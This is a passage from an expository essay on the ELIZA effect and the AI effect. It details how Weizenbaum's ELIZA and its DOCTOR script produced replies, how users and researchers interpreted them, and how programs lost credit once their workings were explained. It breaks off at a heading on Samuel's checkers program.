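# The ELIZA effect and the AI effect: giving machines too much and too little credit for intelligence

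## The two effects and the period they come from

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to read more understanding, feeling or intelligence into a computer program's output than the program has. It is named after ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. The AI effect is the opposite tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, or once people learn how the machine does it. People first remarked on both tendencies in the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI). The field's name comes from a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, as Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*.

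In a 1995 book, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter illustrated the ELIZA effect with a customer who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it displays "THANK YOU" after accepting a deposit slip. Hofstadter defined the effect as a readiness to find "far more understanding than is warranted" in the symbols, especially words, that a computer puts together (quoted in Harkness, 2017, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*).

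The usual example of the AI effect is checkers. Playing the game well had seemed to take thought, until programs such as Arthur Samuel's did it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do such a thing, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking." Krašovec (2025), who quotes the remark in *The AI effect today*, points out that nobody argues a task needs no intelligence until a machine can do it.

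The ELIZA effect is a mistake by definition, since it means reading more into a machine than is there. Whether the AI effect is a mistake depends on how it is defined. Krašovec defines it as denying a machine's intelligence even when its behaviour is intelligent, which makes it a mistake too. Under the wider definition, it may or may not be one, depending on the case. A person who stops calling checkers a mark of intelligence may be wrong, or may have learned that one can play it well without much of what people mean by intelligence. Here, "over-crediting" means the error of attributing more ability to a machine than the evidence supports, and "under-crediting" means the error of attributing less.

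Both names came after the events they describe, so a witness from the 1960s or 1970s may be reporting one of the effects without naming it. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, lists thirteen sayings from between 1971 and 1988 to the effect that AI is whatever computers cannot do yet, or that it stops being AI once it works. None of them contains the words "AI effect".

Some of those sayings, unlike McCorduck's, are about which field a technique belongs to. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter remarked in 1985 that an AI idea in some sense stops being AI once somebody turns it into a useful system. O'Toole gives the example of programs for symbolic mathematics, which did so well that the work moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. A mathematician could accept that move and still think that doing integrals takes intelligence. Here, "the AI effect" refers only to cases where people stop thinking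 that the ability itself takes intelligence.

### What a symbolic program is

The programs that first gave rise to the two effects were nearly all symbolic. A symbolic program applies explicit rules, written in advance by programmers, to symbols such as words, formulas or board positions. Bender contrasts this with the statistical approach, or machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts patterns from example data and uses them on new inputs. Today's chatbots are statistical. Researchers tried both approaches, but symbolic programs led the field from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, called the symbolic era below.

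SME, a program from the end of that period, shows what working on symbols amounts to. It took descriptions of two situations and looked for an analogy between them. One of its showpieces was an analogy between water flowing through a pipe and heat flowing through a metal bar. The computer received a short list of statements for each situation. The water list contained items like "Liquid (water)" and "Greater (Pressure (beaker), Pressure (vial))". The heat list had a matching structure, with temperature in place of pressure. The program then paired the terms in corresponding places, matching pressure with temperature and water with heat. If every noun in both lists were consistently replaced with a nonsense word, the pairing would be the same, because nothing in the procedure depends on what "water" means. In the passages that Harkness extracts, Hofstadter calls such terms "empty tokens that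 have the form of English words".

Hofstadter objected to the sentence that people wrote next, "the computer made an analogy between heat flow and water flow". To make an analogy about water, he argued, a program would have to know what water is: that it is wet, that gravity affects it, that it takes the shape of its container, that wood floats on it, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. Moson quotes the passage at length in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*. Hofstadter granted that the program had constructed a correspondence between two data structures, but denied that it had any idea of heat or water when it did so.

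He also had a stake in this, as he acknowledged. His own group wrote programs that found analogies between short strings of letters such as abc and xyz, and publicity for programs that seemed to reason about physics made his group's work look trivial. That is a reason to check his account of SME against the lists, and it does match them on what went into the program.

An observer in the 1960s rarely had such lists to look at. *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019) describes a 1965 demonstration at Stanford of the Doctor program, a close relative of ELIZA. The program was based at the university's AI laboratory, a few miles away. The visitor sat at a teletype, a keyboard with no screen that printed the replies letter by letter on a roll of paper. During the session he could learn about the program only from that printout, so he could not see or count its rules, or tell which of his words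 had triggered one.

Bender argues from research in linguistics that readers understand a sentence by asking what its author must have been trying to convey with those words, which involves imagining an author who has beliefs and purposes. She says people do this by reflex, even when a mechanical process produced the sentence. A printed list of checkers moves triggers this reflex much less. This may be part of why conversation programs supply most of the examples of the ELIZA effect and game programs supply many of the examples of the AI effect.

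### Who judged, and what they attributed

An attribution is an observer's judgment that a machine has some mental ability, whether or not it does. The people who made attributions differed widely in what they knew. A lay user uses or watches a program without knowing how it works. An AI expert builds or studies AI programs. A domain expert is skilled at the task the program performs, as a psychiatrist is at therapy, and may know nothing about programming.

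Some observers are hard to classify. The visitor at the Stanford teletype was Andrei Yershov, a world-renowned Soviet computer scientist. He knew that a computer was at the other end, yet within a few exchanges he was typing out his worries about his wife and children. McCorduck does not say whether he knew the program's rules, so it is hard to tell which kind of observer he was that afternoon. It is also hard to tell what he attributed to the program, if anything, since people confide in diaries too. Kenneth Colby, who ran the Doctor project, was both a domain expert, as a psychiatrist, and a builder. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, reports his argument that patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month if they were lucky, and that a program available at any time would be better than that, whatever its drawbacks. One can hold that view without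 believing that the program understood anyone.

Colby's argument was about competence, the first of four things that observers may attribute to a machine. Competence at a task is the easiest to check, because it can be judged by results. According to Bolter (1984), computers of the day played checkers and backgammon about as well as any human and could defeat any amateur at chess.

Attributing understanding to a program goes further than attributing competence, because it means that the program has some grasp of what its symbols are about. SME shows that a program can be competent with little or no understanding, since it can correctly pair heat with water when it has only a few lines of information about either.

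General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. In the questions and answers she wrote for the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck remarks that if one includes arithmetic, machines have been "smarter" than people for more than a century. Asked whether general-purpose machines as smart as humans existed, she answered "Not yet." A collection of narrow successes can look like general intelligence, particularly when they share a name. Bender objects to the term "AI" because it covers chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and a listener may picture one flexible system that does all these tasks.

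The fourth attribution is feeling, which covers gratitude, sympathy and conscious experience generally. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) weighs the evidence for consciousness in several systems under a range of theoretical stances on what consciousness requires. ELIZA served as a check on the method, since a stance that implied ELIZA was conscious would presumably imply the same of anything. Each stance started from a one in six probability that ELIZA was conscious, and the highest result was 0.03. The figures depend on the modellers' judgments, but the agreement across rival stances supports about as firm a conclusion as the subject allows.

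Writers on the ELIZA effect differ on what people wrongly attribute to machines, so two authors who both report the effect may be reporting different errors. Hofstadter defines it in terms of understanding, but his cash machine example involves attributing feeling. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes the effect as attributing human characteristics such as intelligence or consciousness. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which applies the term to ChatGPT, describes it more loosely as attributing processes and abilities more complicated than the system deserves.

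The objection from McCorduck's critics is ambiguous in the same way. A critic who says "That's not thinking" might mean that the checkers program understands nothing, or that it can do nothing besides play checkers. Either way, the critic can admit that the program wins. McCorduck's own answer is that smart computers don't really think if thinking can happen only inside a human skull, but they do if making difficult judgments and choosing among plausible alternatives counts as thinking. She and her critics may have disagreed more about the meaning of "thinking" than about the program. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* combines the two positions, suggesting that one might marvel at how much machines accomplish without any genuine intelligence.

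### The usual picture

The usual account is that naive users gave machines too much credit because they saw fluent output and knew nothing of the rules behind it, while experts knew the rules and gave too little. This account is plausible and has some support. Bolter reports that AI programmers themselves still considered chess and logical puzzles "too mechanical and specialized", even though their programs had become good at them.

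There are also early signs that it is too neat. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was startled by the exaggerated attributions that "even a well-educated audience" would make to a technology it did not understand. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), which quotes him, adds that many of these people had the opportunity to know how the program worked. Hofstadter went further, writing in the extracts under the title *CCM* that people accepted humanlike descriptions of computers far too easily "both outside and within the field". He criticizes professionals in cognitive science most harshly.

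The other claim, that experts gave machines too little credit, is weaker than it looks. McCorduck mentions critics in her remark but does not say they were AI experts. She puts the experts on the opposite side, writing that "most people in AI" consider what the programs do a form of thinking. The sayings in O'Toole's list come largely from inside the field, but several read as complaints that other people keep changing what counts as intelligence. Bolter's programmers may only have been ambitious.

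Krašovec divides the two effects by period instead. He argues that the ELIZA effect was common and the AI effect relatively rare while programs performed weakly, and that this reversed as performance improved. The thirteen sayings by 1988 don't fit this account well, though a count of jokes is a poor measure of how common an attitude was.

Both versions are testable claims about who judged what. Testing them on a particular judgment requires knowing what the observer had seen of the program, which of the four abilities the observer attributed to it or denied it, and what the program could actually do. Much of the popular history leaves out at least one of these. For example, an anecdote about somebody confiding in a teletype usually leaves out which abilities that person attributed to the program.

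Anyone estimating how close we are to general AI, a machine able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, has to start from what existing machines can do. Giving those machines too much credit makes general AI seem close, while giving them too little makes it seem far off, or makes the progress of the last few years look like none at all. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field, complained of reading every day that computers play chess, translate languages and recognize patterns, and "will soon be able to take over our jobs". The forecast about jobs relied on those abilities. Yet six years earlier an official American review, the ALPAC report, had found the results of machine translation so disappointing that funding fell away. Chess programs really were improving, but readers still had to judge how far skill at chess was evidence that computers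 could do people's jobs.

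## How ELIZA gave users the impression of being understood

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. A user sat at a typewriter connected to a distant IBM 7094 computer, typed a sentence or two and pressed the carriage return twice. The computer typed its reply on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the program's rules fully enough for other programmers to write their own copies, so anyone can compare what people thought the program was doing with what it did.

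ELIZA had two parts, a program and a script. The program searched the user's sentence for patterns and rearranged its words. The script listed which words to search for and what to print when the program found them. Changing the script changed the conversation, and by 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The most famous script, DOCTOR, made the program answer roughly like a psychotherapist.

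### From a typed sentence to a reply

The program read the user's sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords, so the program recognized very few of the words that people typed. In the same pass it swapped the pronouns, turning "I" into "you" and "my" into "your", and vice versa. When it reached a comma or a full stop, it discarded everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it had not. The reply therefore depended on a single phrase, even if the user had typed a paragraph.

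Some keywords had a numerical rank, and ELIZA responded to the highest-ranked keyword in the input. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", which contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". If the program had responded to the first keyword, it might have printed "You say you know everybody laughed at you". With "everybody" ranked above "I", it could print "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. The program stored the rank but not this reasoning.

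In the complete DOCTOR script, which Weizenbaum printed as an appendix to *ELIZA*, the words "computer" and "machine" have a rank of 50, and the next highest, "name", has a rank of 15. A user who typed "Are you a computer" would therefore get a reply such as "Do computers worry you". Whatever Weizenbaum intended, this turned the question most likely to expose the program into a question about the user.

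Once it had a keyword, the program tried that keyword's decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. In a template, a word stands for itself and a 0 stands for any number of words, including none. Weizenbaum works through the sentence "It seems that you hate me" with the template (0 YOU 0 ME). The template cuts the sentence into four parts:

(1) It seems that (2) you (3) hate (4) me

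A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) is a stock phrase in which the program replaces the 3 with the third part of the user's sentence. The result is "What makes you think I hate you". The program has dropped "It seems that" and copied "hate" without using its meaning. If the user had typed "It seems that you blorp me", the reply would have been "What makes you think I blorp you". Nonsense words likewise made no difference to SME, the analogy program.

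Weizenbaum simplified the example a little. In the DOCTOR script, the program swapped the pronouns before it tried any template, so it was working on "It seems that I hate you". It first tried two narrower templates, one for sentences like "you remind me of" and one for "you are". When both failed, it tried (0 I 0 YOU), which matched. The script lists seven reassembly rules for that template, and the program went through them in order before reusing any. At the start of a session, the reply would be "Why do you think I hate you". Weizenbaum's version would appear only the third time a sentence matched the template. Rotating the replies hid repetition, one of the easiest signs of a machine.

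Often the user's sentence contained no keyword. The simplest solution was a stock reply that suits almost any sentence, and the DOCTOR script had four, including "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you". A more impressive solution was to return to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy of that sentence. Later, if a sentence had no keywords and an internal counter was in the right state, the program replied with the oldest stored copy.

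The conversation that Weizenbaum published ends with this device. Early on, the user complains that her boyfriend made her come here. Several exchanges later, after saying that her father is afraid of everybody, she types "Bullies." That word was not in the program's dictionary, so the program went back to the complaint about the boyfriend, which it had stored because it contained the word "my." It asks whether what she just said has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The question reads like the insight of a therapist who has been listening for a connection between the two men.

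An earlier reply in the same conversation seems sympathetic. The user reports being depressed, and the program prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The script has a template that matches "you are" followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", with any number of words in between. If one follows the published rules by hand, "I am not sad" also fits the template. The reply leaves out "not", so the program would print "I am sorry to hear you are sad".

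Other inputs produced nonsense. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes restoring an early version of ELIZA from a printout found in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021 and running it on a simulated IBM 7094. When the user typed "my foot itches", the program replied sensibly with "Why do you say your foot itches". When the user typed "your foot itches", it replied "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". Both rules copy whatever follows the pronoun into a gap. A whole clause can follow "why do you say", but "concerned over" needs a noun, and the program could not tell the two apart. The restored version also crashed if the user typed a number, as in "you are 999 today".

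### What the user supplied

ELIZA could fail in many ways, so Weizenbaum needed a setting in which users would excuse its failures. He chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can act as though they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

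The DOCTOR script imitated Carl Rogers's school of therapy, in which the therapist avoids directing the patient. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a therapist is expected to ask questions, evade the patient's questions and disclose nothing personal. A program with no knowledge and no life has to do all that anyway. In an interview with McCorduck, quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum said the technique was "not cheating" and compared it to a cocktail party, where people give suitable replies to remarks they have not really followed.

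Weizenbaum also gave users instructions before their first conversation with DOCTOR, which he described a year after the first paper in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. He told them to imagine having a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were talking to one, and under no circumstances to step out of the role. Some of the replies were "not very spectacular" even when people followed these instructions, and the replies got worse remarkably fast once people stopped following them.

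Weizenbaum used ordinary conversation to explain why the illusion held and when it failed. A speaker makes assumptions about the other person, often generous ones, and keeps them as long as the replies can be interpreted to fit. An odd reply does not necessarily lower the speaker's opinion of the other person. The speaker may invent a more complicated reason for the reply, and may then think more highly of the other person than before. But when there are too many of these excuses, or they start to contradict each other, the speaker can abandon that opinion entirely and decide that the other person is not so smart after all.

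If this account is right, some errors should do more damage than others. A patient who types "I am not sad" and gets condolences for being sad might take the reply as a therapist's shrewd remark about denial, so the mistake would help the program. "Why are you concerned over my foot itches" can't be excused in the same way, because therapists are expected to speak grammatically. A user might take the first such reply for a typing error, but probably not the fourth. Weizenbaum had asked in 1966 how one might degrade ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stopped believing in it, but he did not test this prediction.

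Weizenbaum tested his account on his readers in 1967. After reprinting the conversation about the boyfriend, he remarked that anyone who had found it smooth had gone a long way towards confirming his claim about how much people contribute to a conversation. Apart from the last one, each of the program's replies depended only on the sentence just before it, so readers supplied any other continuity themselves.

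How far the users were wrong depends partly on what counts as understanding. In 1966 Weizenbaum held that the crucial test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. DOCTOR could not, because it discarded nearly everything users told it. A user could say he was unmarried and later complain about his wife, and the program would carry on as before. By 1967 Weizenbaum had written a new version with a memory and the ability to calculate. When a user told it that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for the area, the program checked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it checked whether to treat the ball as a sphere. The user said yes, and the program gave the correct area. When the user then asked for the diameter, it answered without checking again.

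That program did draw conclusions, over a very small range of facts. Weizenbaum argued that even people never fully understand each other, so understanding always means understanding well enough for some purpose. Although he is known for debunking ELIZA, he wrote that the programs in his 1967 paper had, in this limited sense, "understood what they were being told". On his view, a DOCTOR user who thought the program had recognized that the conversation was about family was nearly right, because the script labelled words such as "mother" and "brother" as family words. The user would have been wrong to think that the program also grasped what was troubling the family.

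### Taking the program for a person

People often confuse three separate claims about ELIZA's users: that they thought a human was typing the replies, that they told the program their secrets, and that they believed it understood them. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Weizenbaum wrote in his 1966 paper that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not report how many there were, what he had told them beforehand, or what finally changed their minds. He called the result a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous.

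The comparison with Alan Turing's test overstates ELIZA's success. In the game Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to work out which of them is a machine. Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Whereas Turing's interrogator is trying to expose the machine, DOCTOR's users had instructions to act as patients and stay in the part. Somebody following those instructions would never type "your foot itches" to see what happened. ELIZA's success with cooperative users therefore doesn't show that it could fool a suspicious interrogator.

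Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly as a platform for experiments on how people interpret what a computer prints, with DOCTOR as a demonstration. The full title of the 1966 paper describes a program for the study of communication between people and machines. In an unpublished outline found among his papers, Weizenbaum also planned experiments, which he never ran, on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Shrager wrote one of the best-known copies of ELIZA and has spent years on its history, so he may be inclined to find a serious purpose in it, but the outline is good evidence that Weizenbaum had one.

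At Massachusetts General Hospital, the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton and his colleagues Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch used ELIZA for research and published two papers in 1967. They wanted to study conversation between two people, which is difficult because each person keeps adjusting to the other. Since ELIZA followed the same rules with everybody, they could hold one side of the conversation constant and look at how the other side varied. They used their own script, called YapYap. In one exchange, a subject typed that they had been very depressed, and the program replied with a request to hear more about these feelings.

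The hospital group noted that plausible conversations of this kind often led to arguments over whether the computer was intelligent, and that these arguments distracted people from what the program could teach about communication. According to Shrager, researchers have since found the transcripts from the group's subjects together with the YapYap script, and have shown that the script reproduces the machine's side of the conversations exactly. The transcripts don't establish what a subject believed about the program, because someone who thinks a doctor is typing and someone who is playing along as a patient can type the same sentences.

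The transcripts were among the papers of Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who studied the everyday methods people use to make sense of one another. He had been running experiments on something close to ELIZA, without a computer, since 1946. In a version from the late 1950s, he told participants that they were helping to explore alternative means of psychotherapy. Each participant used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. After each answer, the participant disconnected the counsellor and commented on the answer. The participants did not know that the answers were random.

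Eisenmann and colleagues recount that participants heard the random answers as replies to their questions. Many said they had seen at once what the counsellor meant. If an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he meant. They often came away satisfied, and Garfinkel found that in many cases they were more satisfied than one would expect them to be with real advice that took less work to interpret.

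This is a problem for explanations that credit ELIZA's success to the cleverness of its rules. Garfinkel's counsellor had no keywords and no memory, and gave replies that had no connection with the questions, yet people found sense in them. But Garfinkel had falsely told the participants that a human being was considering their problems, and they believed him. The experiment therefore shows how much sense people will find in replies once they take for granted that somebody is behind them. It does not show that replies alone will persuade people that somebody is there. Garfinkel recognized this limitation, and in a 1966 grant proposal he suggested varying what users of a conversational program were led to believe about their partner.

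Another problem with the anecdotes is that most people who have used "ELIZA" never used Weizenbaum's program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a consulting company near MIT, wrote a version in Lisp soon after the 1966 paper came out, and it spread through universities over the network that became the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed Shrager's version in BASIC, which was only a couple of pages long, and owners of home computers typed it in and altered it. Weizenbaum's original turned up in 2021, after nobody had seen it for at least 50 years. A story about somebody taken in by ELIZA in the 1980s is probably about a different program with different replies.

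### Confiding in a program

The best-known story about ELIZA, which Weizenbaum first told in 1967, is about his secretary. She had watched him work on the program over a long period, and one day she asked if she might talk with it. He looked on while she typed a few sentences. Then she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum made clear that she knew she was talking to a machine, and he offered the incident as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

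He told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and Berry and Ciston (2024) quote both versions. In the later one, the secretary has watched him for "many months" and so "surely knew" that it was merely a program. She no longer asks permission, and Weizenbaum no longer mentions watching her type. The context of the story changed much more than these details. He now uses it to illustrate how deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer and how "unequivocally" they treated it as human, before concluding that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

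The story has kept growing. Eisenmann and colleagues, who are otherwise careful with the record, write that "some of his office workers" sought time alone with the program. Later writers have also often assumed that the secretary was the woman in the published conversation, whose boyfriend made her come. Weizenbaum called that woman a "user" in his 1966 and 1967 papers and a "young lady" elsewhere, and did not identify her as his secretary. An informant who worked with him in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston that the secretary was the original "young lady", but they leave the question open.

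The published conversation is also not quite a record of one session. In an archived version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, her mother does not appear, and the line in which she admits to needing some help is missing. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably assembled the text from several conversations, and they raise the possibility that the woman is a composite. But Lane and colleagues got the restored program to reproduce nearly all of ELIZA's replies, using the published script with its misprints corrected. The exceptions came from features that their early version lacked. The conversation is therefore decent evidence of what ELIZA could do, but poor evidence of what any particular woman felt.

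In the 1967 version of the secretary's story, her employer was standing there reading what she typed, a detail that Weizenbaum dropped in 1976 and that may matter most. She might have sent him away because she felt that the program understood her and wanted to be alone with it, but she might equally have wanted to type something personal or silly without her boss looking on. Her request is about as likely on one explanation as on the other, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

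Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that privacy may have been part of ELIZA's appeal. A human therapist needs professional rules to guarantee confidentiality, but someone typing to a machine in the 1960s could feel that no one was listening. In this view, people confided in ELIZA because they knew it was not a person, which is nearly the opposite of the usual moral. Nobody seems to have recorded the secretary's reasons, which weakens both this suggestion and Weizenbaum's own interpretation. In August 2024, Berry and Ciston said they were now highly certain of the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

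People may also confide in a program because they need to confide in something, as Yershov may have done at the Stanford teletype. In a 2019 article that Eisenmann and colleagues quote, Bassett distinguishes the code called ELIZA from the "comfort found in the machine" by its users. That comfort could be real even if the code understood nothing. Weizenbaum's word "delusional" largely overlooks this possibility, since a delusion requires a false belief and people can feel relief without one.

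### Believing that the program understands

The most important claim for the ELIZA effect is that people who knew they were using a program believed it understood them. Hofstadter wrote that ELIZA's superficial tricks had convinced some people that it understood everything they said, and even that it empathized with them. For evidence he pointed to a literature in which Weizenbaum's 1976 book is prominent. Weizenbaum is a better witness because he watched many people use the program, but he too gives a general impression with hardly any details. Some users probably held the belief, but how many did, and how firmly, is much less clear than the fame of the effect suggests.

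Weizenbaum's instructions make it harder to tell whether users believed ELIZA understood them. He asked people to pretend they were speaking to a psychiatrist, and they typed as if they were. A user who was playing along or having fun would type the same things as one who was convinced. Playing along cannot explain everything, because a person can start out pretending and end up believing, and the subjects who were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human had presumably stopped pretending. But an intimate transcript is weak evidence of what the user believed unless someone also asked the user what was going on.

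Eisenmann and colleagues object that users were not deluded, because they were doing what everyone does in every conversation. Garfinkel thought that people in conversation rely on what he called trust conditions. Each assumes that the other is following the same rules, and treats the other as competent until something shows otherwise. When a reply is unclear, the listener looks for a reading that makes it fit, lets small oddities pass, and asks for clarification if that fails. ELIZA produced words in the right places, and its users made sense of them out of habit. At a meeting with the hospital researchers in March 1968, Garfinkel compared the program to one of two violinists, who could know every note of their own part and still not know what the music was until the other player came in.

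Garfinkel tried to disrupt the user's part in the conversation to see it more clearly. In February 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, he ran tests on LYRIC, a teaching program that he and his student William Korn had adapted to converse like ELIZA. In one session he typed almost nothing except "Uh", "Well" and rows of dots. The program printed a request to elaborate, then "I understand perfectly. Tell me more." After several more pauses, it printed that its opinion wasn't important, followed by "Machine down". In another session, Korn typed in the words of a Beatles song until the program printed a message excusing itself. Korn also wrote a script that answered any sentence containing "my" with "Your what?"

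"I understand perfectly" is an absurd reply to "Well" and some dots. In reply to someone describing a real worry, it would sound attentive, although the program would have understood just as little. The sessions illustrate Garfinkel's point well, but they are less useful as evidence about ordinary users, because the investigators were doing the typing, knew the script and were trying to break it. The archive holds fifteen of these sessions. They probably stopped because a grant application failed, and Garfinkel published none of the work.

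Shrager reaches a similar view from psychology. People interpret all the time, he says, and could not function otherwise. The illusion of understanding comes from that normal process, just as a magic trick depends on normal eyesight, and people usually correct a mistaken interpretation easily once it matters. This is a persuasive account of where the impression comes from, but it does not make the impression true. A user can supply most of the meaning in a conversation through ordinary interpretation and then mistakenly give the program credit for it.

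Eisenmann and colleagues would resist the comparison, because they decline to say whether ELIZA's intelligence is real and want to describe how people come to treat it as real or unreal. That is a reasonable limit for a sociologist to set, but ELIZA is unusual in that its script is available and shows what the program could do with a sentence. The script can be used to refute a user's claim that the program knew what she meant by "bullies", though not a claim that the conversation was meaningful. The objection is therefore a strong argument against the word "delusional" but a much weaker one against the ELIZA effect itself. The talk of delusion came after Weizenbaum's account from the 1960s, which described generous assumptions and gradual excuses and was already close to Garfinkel's.

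The psychologist Sherry Turkle's description of the effect fits both accounts. In a passage quoted by Berry and Ciston, she writes that very small amounts of interactivity cause people to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object". This projection is the ordinary work that Garfinkel studied, but by calling the object "undeserving", Turkle makes a judgment that he avoided. Whether an object deserves the credit is a separate question, which requires examining the object itself.

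In a more recent case, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and published a transcript of an interview with it to support his claim. Unlike the secretary, he said publicly what he believed about the machine, and he credited it with feeling, which goes beyond understanding. He knew that LaMDA was a program, and he was not a lay user. News coverage described his mistake as an instance of the ELIZA effect, and Google fired him.

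Lemoine's interview with LaMDA shows that a program's statements about itself are weak evidence of understanding. When Lemoine asked whether ELIZA had been a person, LaMDA described ELIZA, accurately enough, as a collection of keywords tied to phrases in a database, and added that LaMDA itself used language "with understanding and intelligence". A system trained on human writing can produce that claim whether or not it is true. ELIZA could produce a similar one with far less machinery, since "I understand" is one of the four stock replies to the word "yes" in the DOCTOR script. ELIZA's script cannot show what LaMDA lacked, however, because LaMDA was a vastly more capable program built by statistical methods.

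## How programs lost credit once their workings were explained

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules partly to make readers think less of the program. He opened the 1966 paper with the saying that "to explain is to explain away", which he thought was truest in artificial intelligence. Programs in that field could dazzle even an experienced observer. Once someone explained a program in plain language, the observer saw a collection of procedures, each easy to follow, and thought "I could have written that". The observer then moved the program, Weizenbaum wrote, from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. He said that few programs had ever needed this re-evaluation more than ELIZA, and that he wrote the paper to cause it.

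Weizenbaum returned to this aim in the paper's closing lines, which Shrager quotes. He hoped to rob ELIZA further of an "aura of magic" that he blamed partly on its psychological subject matter. Seen coldly, he said, it was a translating processor, a program that turns one string of text into another.

This is the AI effect, in which a program impresses people, they learn how it works, and they stop counting what it does as intelligent. Weizenbaum was describing a general pattern, and he named no program that had lost credit this way and no observer who had changed his mind. His observer also does not fit well with the usual account, in which naive users give machines too much credit and experts too little, because the same person is impressed at first and dismissive once he learns how the program works.

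ELIZA itself was a poor example of a program losing credit once its workings were explained. In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum complained of a widespread belief that the program had demonstrated a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language, although he had tried to say the opposite in his paper on ELIZA. Many of the people who believed this had probably never read his explanation, so their belief is not evidence that a program keeps its credit with people who understand how it works. But publishing ELIZA's rules evidently did not lower its reputation among people who heard about the program and not the rules.

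### Minsky's remark and a measure of success

Weizenbaum had described the same reaction four years earlier, in a trade magazine article about a program that played gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. He had apparently designed the strategy, and R. C. Shepardson wrote the program. Weizenbaum called the strategy simple and, as Shrager points out, was more interested in the program's "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" than in how well it played.

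Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, suggested in several talks that an activity will seem somehow intelligent to an observer who cannot understand how it produces its results. Weizenbaum (1962) reported this in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* and went on to say that an observer who finally begins to understand often feels a little fooled, and then calls the behaviour "merely mechanical" or "algorithmic". He did not mark where Minsky's remark stopped and his own comment began, so the part about feeling fooled may be his.

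In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, Minsky wrote that to him "intelligence" denoted little more than "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem's content can seem trivial once one understands the proof. Nobody accuses a mathematician of trickery when this happens. Minsky's account suggests that programs lost credit because of how people use the word "intelligent", whereas Weizenbaum suspected programmers of setting out to deceive.

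In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that stayed unpublished for twenty years, Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider an object intelligent, while another who had found out the rules of its behaviour might not.

From the idea that programmers set out to fool people, Weizenbaum derived a half-joking measure of a programmer's success:

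success = percentage of observers fooled × length of time before they catch on

Weizenbaum's measure multiplies the percentage of people a program fools by the number of minutes they stay fooled. A program that fools 80 per cent of its audience for ten minutes scores 800, and one that fools 20 per cent for an hour scores 1,200. People who follow an explanation of how the program works are no longer fooled, so they stop adding to its score. Weizenbaum added that the highest IQs obviously belonged to programs so complicated, or so badly documented, that their own authors had lost track of them.

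The joke has a serious side, because the formula measures the audience's ignorance rather than how well the program does its task. A weak gomoku program with obscure code could score higher than a strong one with clear code. Minsky's remark has the same limitation. Both predict that people will give a program less credit once they understand it, but neither helps decide whether their judgment was more accurate before or after.

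"I could have written that" is an odd reason to think less of a program, because it concerns the observer's programming skill rather than what the program can do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, beat him even though he had written it.

### Samuel's checkers program

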